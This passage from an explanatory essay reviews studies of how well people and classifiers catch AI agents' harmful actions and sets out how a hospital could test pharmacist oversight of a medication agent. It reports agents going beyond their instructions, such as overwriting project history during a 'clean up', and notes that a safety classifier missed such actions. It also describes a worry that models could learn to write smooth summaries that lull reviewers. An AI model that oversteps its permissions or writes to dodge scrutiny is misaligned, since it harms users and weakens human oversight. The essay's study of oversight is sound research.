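| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People and the classifier both missed 110 commands, or 10.4% of the total. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 9.5%, since people missed 86.4% of commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. The correlation between their errors was only about 0.09, but it couldn't have exceeded 0.14 with miss rates this far apart, so their errors overlapped more than the correlation suggests. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5.2% (6 of 116) of the ones it missed.

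If a command had to get past both the person and the classifier, the two together would have blocked 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. If their errors had been independent, the gain would still have been only about 16. Overlap between errors matters a great deal when both members of a team are fairly good, as in the laboratory examples, but here the main problem is that people caught so little.

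Nobody in the study worked with the classifier, so the table combines decisions that the people and the classifier made separately. The British mammography trial showed that such a calculation can be far from what happens when people use an aid. People who knew that a classifier had already approved a command might check it even less, or they might check more carefully if they saw only a few doubtful commands a day.

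### What the study can't settle

The testers worked in an environment Anthropic had set up for the study, so a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets customers leave the agent running for longer. These points don't show that the numbers are wrong, but they are good reasons for someone else to repeat the study with people working on their own projects.

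People working on their own projects also know things that the testers didn't. An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" some code hadn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know best what they meant, so they could help catch these cases. Some of the 52 actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action, so people do stop some of them in practice.

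In that post Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of critical systems, and in its later announcement it still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. That advice makes sense only if those users are much better reviewers than the testers were.

The announcement doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment. The earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, which suggests that the current one doesn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything.

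Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the groups may have differed in skill or in the work they gave the agent. The percentages also depend on how often the system flags each kind of session. For example, if it flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, such harm would turn up in about 6 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

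### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many permission prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start. Still, a drop of this size is consistent with automation complacency.

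Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because someone whose agent proposed 97 harmless commands and 3 bad ones would be right to approve 97%. Anthropic contrasts the 3% rejection rate for single commands with a 39% rate when the agent proposes a plan for a whole task. People probably read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes.

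Plans are also easier to judge than single commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval and finds that the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least information. Even a short command can be impossible to judge. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. It analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained what the command would do (a few cases involved both). Reports of damage can't show how often review prevented it, but they suggest that many failures have causes other than inattention.

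Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point either started a session this way or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure more than trust in the agent.

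Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to review its actions more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which is not a significant difference. Reading the finished code can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review, including destructive commands. The answers are self-reported, and the survey can't show that one habit causes the other.

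### Faults in finished work

Someone reviewing finished work has more information than someone reviewing a single command, and can run tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent wrote correct code on two tasks, code with a visible fault that made the automatic checks fail on two, and code with a silent fault that passed the checks on two. In a billing task, for example, the silent fault was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

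People fixed the silent fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded result (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a weak safeguard.

Few of them had simply accepted the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

| Stage that the review reached | Tasks (of 71) |
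|---|---|
| Any check beyond the compulsory ones | 65 |
| A check on something the task specifically required | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognising the fault | 30 |
| Fixing it | 26 |

Two more faults were fixed in other ways. The largest drop comes after the first stage, where people often reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. Neither would necessarily reveal the billing fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks people produced evidence of the fault but didn't realise what it meant. Passing the automatic checks probably reassured them, much as an unmarked X-ray reassured the screening staff in the mammography studies.

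People with more programming skill fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

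A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. When a silent fault came immediately after a visible one, people fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the extra vigilance wears off quickly, but they are rightly cautious, since only six people supplied those 11 tasks. The drop is also oddly large. If vigilance had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, the rate when the silent fault came before the visible one. Success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a few hard tasks could have lowered the rate a lot in such a small group, although the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

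### Better records of what the agent did

If reviewers miss mistakes because they look in the wrong places, a clearer account of the agent's work might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this idea in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and keeps a log of its steps, with screenshots.

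In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and could check its full log. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of finished work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so the checklist's questions may have been easier. People's explanations are more informative than these percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's procedure looked reasonable, and a flowchart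 shows the procedure but not mistakes in carrying it out.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the log and compared it with the plain log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without it, but the published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. Accuracy rose only because people wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers with the checklist. They also caught errors faster with it, in an average of 230 seconds compared with 271. However, they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

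Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in the catch rate. But the checklist had a weakness that a larger study wouldn't fix. It relied on the agent's own log, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick.

### Supervising an agent on deceptive websites

The person and the agent can also both face dark patterns, which are deceptive designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a consent box that is already ticked. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks on these sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent and either let the video play to approve its actions or skipped the task to object.

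Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the trap 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising the agent. They did better with the agent on ten patterns, worse on two, and tied at 100% on four. Tang and colleagues count the four ties as improvements, for a total of 14.

This is augmentation, but it doesn't show what the supervisor added to the agent. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator had avoided 11 of the patterns with nobody watching. On the other five it had stopped and asked the user what to do. Those five were also the hardest for people:

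| Dark pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |

On average, supervisors avoided these mistakes 54% of the time. An agent that is good at knowing when to stop may therefore still pass its hardest decisions to someone who gets nearly half of them wrong. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the average is more reliable than any single percentage.

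Even the 54% may overstate how well the supervisors did. People often ended a task without having spotted the trap, because the agent had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and this counted as avoiding the trap. In everyday use, people who kept stopping the agent for such reasons would get little work out of it. Several participants also admitted that they had looked only at the product the agent chose and ignored the rest of the page, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling.

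### Why catch rates differ so much

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports a much higher catch rate than Anthropic does, although the participants had no professional background in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action blocked the excessive ones 59.6% of the time and allowed the necessary ones 94% of the time. It is debatable whether one of the seven, phoning the airport to confirm a flight, was excessive, and 30 of 34 people allowed it. Without that action, the catch rate would be 68%.

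| Study | What people reviewed | How common the faults were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands | One per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Computer code | One task in three had a silent fault | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Answers found on the web | One answer in two | 54% |
| Yan | Actions described in plain language | 7 actions in 18 | 60% |

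People did better where faults were common, perhaps because those who keep finding problems keep looking for them. But the studies also differ in many other ways. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday words, including the amount of money or the data involved, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about whether they would want an assistant to do similar things, which may have made them more alert. Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use, so nobody should expect a 60% catch rate in a workplace where one action in a thousand is bad.

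Yan also tested whether people do better with fewer prompts. For a second group, an AI model handled eight harmless actions itself and sent people the other ten, including all seven bad ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, no more than the people who saw all eighteen. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting hundreds of prompts might still help.

A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about a bad action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action individually. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already been careful. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so the exact difference is uncertain, but letting users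 set their own rules didn't guarantee better protection.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build agents makes people worse at checking them. An agent produces more steps than anyone can follow and keeps asking for approval, so people begin to approve out of habit. Their own skills also fade, as Bainbridge warned about industrial automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train or evaluate models on users' approvals. Tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, so the models could learn, without any developer intending it, to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. These summaries would make the next reviewer even less likely to look closely.

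The experiments support part of the argument. Anthropic's testers caught less after many prompts, and people supervising Operator tended to look only where it had been. But in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, reviewers fixed 28% of silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after the researchers had shown them how they had done. Some may just have worked out that the tasks contained traps, but the improvement suggests that checking an agent need not wear people down within an hour or so if they learn what they missed. Permission prompts seldom provide that feedback, because someone who approves a harmful command may find out much later or never.

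The claim about lost skills is harder to judge, because none of these experiments followed people for months. Better programmers caught more faults, so losing programming skill would matter. Yet frequent users of agents did no worse than people who seldom used them, which is mild evidence against rapid damage. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on studies of other activities, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing essays seems very different from spotting a dangerous command. They call the feedback loop a potential one, and it is a plausible worry, but none of these experiments tested it.

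Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives little sign of this so far. Knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more freely, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

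Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such tools are necessary but insufficient. For example, the checklist raised confidence without helping people catch more errors. I don't think this counts against better tools in general, since Yan's plain-language prompts were associated with the highest catch rate.

Their proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one decision, and scheduling breaks and regular practice without AI. Some of these conflict. Extra questions at each prompt would add to reviewers' fatigue unless there were far fewer prompts. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Rest alone would not have been enough for Anthropic's testers, who missed about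 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A prompt that explains what the command would do would probably help reviewers like them more than a break.

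## Designing a test that resembles real use

The catch rates in these experiments range from 14% to 60%, and a hospital couldn't use any of them to predict how many of an agent's mistakes its own pharmacists would stop. The hospital has to measure that itself. Suppose it wants an AI agent to change medication orders. The agent reads each patient's record, lowers doses when the kidneys are failing, replaces drugs that are out of stock and cancels duplicates. A pharmacist reviews every change before the pharmacy dispenses anything.

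### What to count

Many medication errors are harmless, so a team that caught every trivial error but missed the dangerous ones would do well on a simple error count. *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders* describes a check of 4,258 orders that pharmacists had written for patients leaving hospital. Ten contained an error. A physician judged that none of the ten could have caused harm, and a pharmacist judged that one could have caused temporary harm.

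The hospital should decide before the test what counts as a harmful order, such as one that could injure the patient if a nurse gave the drug as written. Two clinicians can then judge each final order without knowing who produced it.

The test should also count results by patient rather than by proposed change. If the agent fails to lower a dose, it proposes nothing for the pharmacist to review, so a test of proposed changes alone would miss the mistake. The results should include correct changes that the pharmacist rejects, as well as delays. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* notes that US hospitals can skip the pharmacist's advance review when a patient is critically ill, because waiting could do harm.

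### The same cases with and without the agent

The test needs three arms. In the first, pharmacists handle the cases without the agent. In the second, the agent handles them in a copy of the records system with nobody checking. In the third, pharmacists review the agent's changes. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose a similar design for software development, with separate arms for people who work alongside the AI and people who review its work afterwards.

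No pharmacist should see the same case twice, because they might remember it. Half the pharmacists can do one set of cases unaided and another with the agent, and the other half can swap the two sets. Agents often give different results when they repeat a task, so recording the agent's output and showing every pharmacist the same version also helps. Otherwise one pharmacist might get an easy mistake to catch and another a hard one. Pharmacists can't question a recording, though, so this works only if they wouldn't normally converse with the agent.

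The average score for each arm isn't enough. An invented set of results for 1,000 deliberately difficult cases shows what a record of who failed on each case adds:

| Pharmacist alone | Agent alone | Cases | Harmful orders after the pharmacist reviews the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 900 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 9 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 34 |

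Working alone, the pharmacists get 50 cases wrong and the agent gets 60 wrong, while together they get 34 wrong. But pharmacists got 15 of those 34 right without the agent, which suggests that the agent misled them. In another 8, the pharmacist overruled or spoiled a correct change. Better explanations might help with both kinds of error, but they would do little for the 9 cases where neither the pharmacist nor the agent had the right answer. Because different pharmacists handle the same case in different arms, some of the 15 may only reflect differences between individuals, so several people should review each case.

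*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes screening in which an AI was the first reader and a radiologist was the second. The radiologist missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of them, but it had correctly flagged the other 13, which the radiologist dismissed. A more accurate AI might have prevented some of the 32 shared misses, but not the 13 that the AI had already flagged.

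### Good, mediocre and poor advice

Pharmacists may do well on average with the agent and still fail badly when it is seriously wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University designed an experiment to find out how much that matters. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, and the university publicised it that August (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025).

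In a study described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

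In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance here means how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other patients, so a fall of more than 100% suggests that they were more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies. Adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the notes pointed to data that contradicted it.

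The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy when working alone. The nurses followed its misleading predictions and got those cases wrong. Anyone who had tested the two separately would have expected the nurses to correct the algorithm.

An average would hide these losses. The middle of each range is a gain of 60% when the AI is at its best and a loss of 108% when it is at its worst. If those cases made up 95% and 5% of patients, average performance would still rise by about 52%, but staff would do worse than guessing for one patient in 20. The experiment used only ten cases and doesn't show how often such predictions occur in a hospital. It also included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether experienced staff resist bad advice better. Even so, the losses were so large that a test with only typical AI output would be hard to defend.

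For the medication agent, testers would sort its output into good, mediocre and poor before the pharmacists see it, then report the pharmacists' results separately for each group. The hospital can then weight the three results by how often the agent produces each kind of output in ordinary use.

### Matching the working day

The reviewers should be pharmacists, because other health workers notice different things. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff prepared an opioid dose in a room full of deliberate hazards. Physicians were more likely to notice a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates. Only 55% of participants noticed the allergy, but 95% drew up the correct volume, so a hospital could raise its overall catch rate just by putting more of the easy errors in the test.

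The test should also give pharmacists their normal workload, with as many orders per hour as they get at the hospital and the usual phone calls, and it should last a whole shift. *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety* reports a survey in which pharmacists in Nebraska blamed most errors on having too much to do. Someone who reviews 20 orders in a quiet room has time to check every one. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which a half-hour test couldn't have revealed.

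To verify an order, a hospital pharmacist considers the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other drugs, and the order's dose, route, frequency and duration. The test has to include all of this information, and finding it should take as much effort as in the real system. If the latest kidney result is four screens away in the real system, a test that shows it next to the agent's proposal would overstate how many errors pharmacists catch on the ward.

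People in the test should be able to intervene in the same ways as they can at work. A pharmacist can normally correct a dose, hold an order or phone the doctor who wrote it. If the test offers only "approve" and "reject", it leaves out the most useful responses. Rejecting a change should also take as much effort as it does at work. A pharmacist who has to phone a busy doctor about every doubtful change will probably question fewer of them than one who only has to press a button.

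The test shouldn't tell participants straight away whether an approval was right, because the pharmacist at work seldom finds out that soon. Experimenters like to give such feedback, but giving it after every case can change how readily people report a rare error.

### Too few errors to count

Even a perfectly realistic test may produce too few errors. The usual formula for the number needed to estimate a catch rate is

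number of errors = 1.96² × *c* × (1 − *c*) ÷ *d*²

where *c* is the catch rate and *d* is the margin of error. The result is largest when *c* is 0.5, which is the safe assumption before anyone has measured it. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 385 errors.

If one change in 1,000 is harmful, the agent has to make 385,000 changes to produce 385 harmful ones. The 4,258 discharge orders in the earlier example took about five days, so 385,000 would take roughly 450 days. Somebody would also have to check all 385,000 independently, because the pharmacist won't have reported the errors they missed. With a margin of 10 points, the test needs only 97 harmful changes, but the agent would still have to make 97,000 changes to produce them.

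One solution is to seed the test with known errors. If the testers put 385 errors among 7,700 changes, the test takes about nine days' work and they already know the right answers. But one change in 20 is then wrong instead of one in 1,000, and people may search differently when they expect to find errors.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Psychologists have studied this problem mostly through visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

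In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found much the same among specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing they were in a study.

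| | Normal work (about 1% cancers) | Study session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy patients wrongly recommended for more tests | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers during normal work, and all six readers in the study session found seven of those. The two settings differed in other ways besides how common cancer was, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. But Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that motivation doesn't explain the difference, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. If pharmacists responded in the same way, a test in which half the changes were wrong could show a catch rate of 88% when the true rate on the wards was 70%. The hospital would then miss two and a half times as many errors as it expected.

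Rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target, not how well they can tell targets from other things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a large shift towards answering "nothing there" when targets were rare (*g* = −1.80), but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. The shift was larger when people received feedback after every trial, perhaps because they were constantly told they had been right to report nothing.

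Pharmacists may not behave like people searching images, because deciding whether a dose is too high for a patient is closer to classifying something than to finding it. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which rarity had the opposite effect when people received no feedback. As examples of a category became rarer, people began to include borderline cases they had previously left out. A pharmacist who seldom saw a real error might likewise start to question doses that were only slightly unusual. No standard correction will therefore turn a catch rate measured with common errors into one for rare errors, so the hospital has to run the test with at least two rates of seeded faults and see which way the catch rate moves.

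### Seeding faults in live work

Airports can test screeners while keeping threats rare. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that a screener who spots the fake learns immediately that it was fake, and that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. Many countries require such a system.

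A hospital could do the same with the medication agent. A few times a day, the software would show the pharmacist either a faulty version of a change the agent had proposed or a faulty order for a fictitious patient. A separate block would stop the pharmacy from dispensing the faulty order even if the pharmacist approved it. The mammography experiment used fictitious names and kept the inserted cases out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported recognising one beforehand. Pharmacists should know about the programme and agree to it, but they should not know which orders are tests.

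At five seeded faults per 1,000 changes, the hospital would need 77,000 changes to collect 385 seeded faults, or about 90 days' work at the rate in the earlier example. Counting the agent's own errors as well, about six changes in 1,000 would be wrong, which is still rare but six times the natural rate.

The faults planted in the test have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) warns that visual flaws and implausible combinations of threat and bag can make the fake threat images shown to airport screeners less effective. Similarly, a pharmacist would soon learn to recognise a tenfold overdose as planted if no real agent would propose it. The best source of faults is the mistakes the agent made in the arm of the test where it worked alone.

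Seeding can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searching a screen for rare letters found 68.0% of them normally and 75.6% when the researchers added trials that always contained a target. But in another experiment, the added trials contained only one of the two letters people were looking for, and they got no better at finding the other. A hospital that seeded only dosing errors might therefore see its catch rate rise while its pharmacists missed as many allergies as before.

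The size of this effect in live work is uncertain. The extra trials made up a quarter of the total in those experiments, far more than five in 1,000. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also reports that inserting such cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. To be safe, the hospital can vary the kinds of fault and have a second pharmacist recheck a random sample of ordinary changes. If the recheck finds kinds of error that the seeded faults don't include, the faults need updating.

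Someone also has to collect the results. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that individual airports had not sent complete results from fake-threat tests to the national database in any of the years it examined, which made the results less useful for improving training.

### Confidence ratings and activity logs

Asking pharmacists whether they trust the agent would be much cheaper, but their answers can't reveal errors that nobody noticed. The nurses in the Ohio State study did not reliably recognise when the AI's predictions were wrong, and programmers were usually confident in code whose silent fault they had missed. People can even misjudge how fast they work. In an experiment by the research organisation METR, recounted in the AI Frontiers article, software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Surveys could still reveal a confusing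 screen or a tool that people avoid. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests regularly asking users whether they can count on an AI and whether they understand its recommendations, alongside checks of its accuracy.

Activity logs record what people did, such as which pages they opened, how long they spent and how many changes they rejected. But a count of rejections doesn't show what share of the errors people caught. At a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous drugs, pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that software had already approved. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* reports that one group found 94 improper prescriptions among 39,798, and another group, working under a different system, found 400 among 39,810. If improper prescriptions were equally common in both sets, the first group missed at least three-quarters of them, and perhaps more,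 because nobody knows how many the second group missed. On its own, a log of the first group's 94 interventions might still look like evidence of careful checking.

A log can also make people look worse than they are. In the opioid simulation, participants typically carried out only one of the seven steps in the formal double-check, but they typically identified or avoided six of the eight hazards. An auditor who counted completed steps would have concluded that almost nobody was checking.

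Kulveit and colleagues argue that researchers need to know whether a signal from a log measures what they think it does before they try to improve it. For the medication agent, the hospital could compare the logs with results on seeded faults. If pharmacists who open the kidney results catch more dosing errors, a drop in how often they open them would be a useful early warning.

### Simulated reviewers

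Developers often use language models to play the part of people in tests. Most evidence on how well this works comes from simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer, using 165 tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models and reached 77.8% with some.

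The simulated customers were too helpful. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to give all their details at once, and when something went wrong they tended to try another approach politely, whereas people might complain. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. With four models trained specifically to imitate people or their opinions, the agent instead did worse than it did with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following complicated instructions.

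Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is, so testers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed number of points. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users made an agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user altered the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

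A simulated pharmacist would probably be a worse substitute than a simulated customer. Kulveit and colleagues note that current simulations are likely to understate fatigue and cognitive biases, which are among the main things a test of oversight has to measure. Anthropic's experiment suggests how large the error could be, since its classifier blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. The classifier wasn't designed to imitate people, but a simulated reviewer that spotted danger equally well would have overstated the human catch rate by just as much.

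Simulated reviewers are still useful for finding broken cases and for comparing many versions of a screen before pharmacists try the best few. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then testing them with people on a smaller set of easy and hard cases. Testers can then see whether the ranking of the agents stays the same.

### Differences between reviewers

The figure of 385 errors assumes that each catch or miss is independent of the others. But a careful pharmacist catches most errors and a careless one misses many, so ten results from one person tell us less than one result from each of ten people. The standard adjustment is

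errors needed = 385 × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of errors each pharmacist reviews and *r* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (always the same). If *r* is 0.1 and each pharmacist reviews 10 errors, the test needs 732 errors and 74 pharmacists. If each reviews 20, it needs 1,117 errors and 56 pharmacists.

Adding more cases can't make up for having too few people. With 12 pharmacists and the same *r*, the margin of error would stay at about 9 percentage points however many errors each reviewed. This matters most to a developer who wants to predict how pharmacists elsewhere will do. A hospital that tests all 12 of its own pharmacists doesn't need to generalize to others until it hires someone new.

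The hospital should also look at how much catch rates vary among staff. An average of 70% could mean that everyone catches 70%, or that half the staff catch 95% and the other half 45%. In the second case, a patient's safety depends largely on who is on duty. Job titles may not identify the weaker reviewers, since Morey, Rayo and Woods report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who recovers from its mistakes.

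### Model updates and fading skills

The hospital has to check the catch rate again whenever the developer replaces the model, and live seeding is a slow way to do it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, the hospital needs about 290 seeded errors before the update and 290 after it, even if it ignores the differences between pharmacists. At five seeded errors per 1,000 changes, each batch of 290 would take about 68 days. A developer that updated its model every two months would have replaced the model before the result was ready.

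It is quicker to start by testing the agent alone. The hospital can run the new version on a fixed set of cases overnight and compare its mistakes with those of the old one. If the new version makes the same kinds of mistakes, no more often, the old catch rate is probably still a fair guide. If new kinds appear, pharmacists can review both versions in a special session with many errors. They will probably catch a larger share of errors than they would in real use, but the comparison should still be informative because the conditions are the same for both versions. The hospital needs to keep some cases secret from the developer, so that nobody can tune the agent to them.

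Testing for the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about takes months. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how well people do without AI on a fresh set of problems before and after they work with it. They have a single session in mind, but the hospital could test pharmacists before the agent arrives and again after three, six and twelve months. It would need several sets of equally difficult cases, given to pharmacists in different orders, so that a set that was harder than intended didn't look like a loss of skill. It would also need a comparison group of pharmacists who hadn't started using the agent, since everyone's scores might rise with practice at the test or fall during a busy winter.

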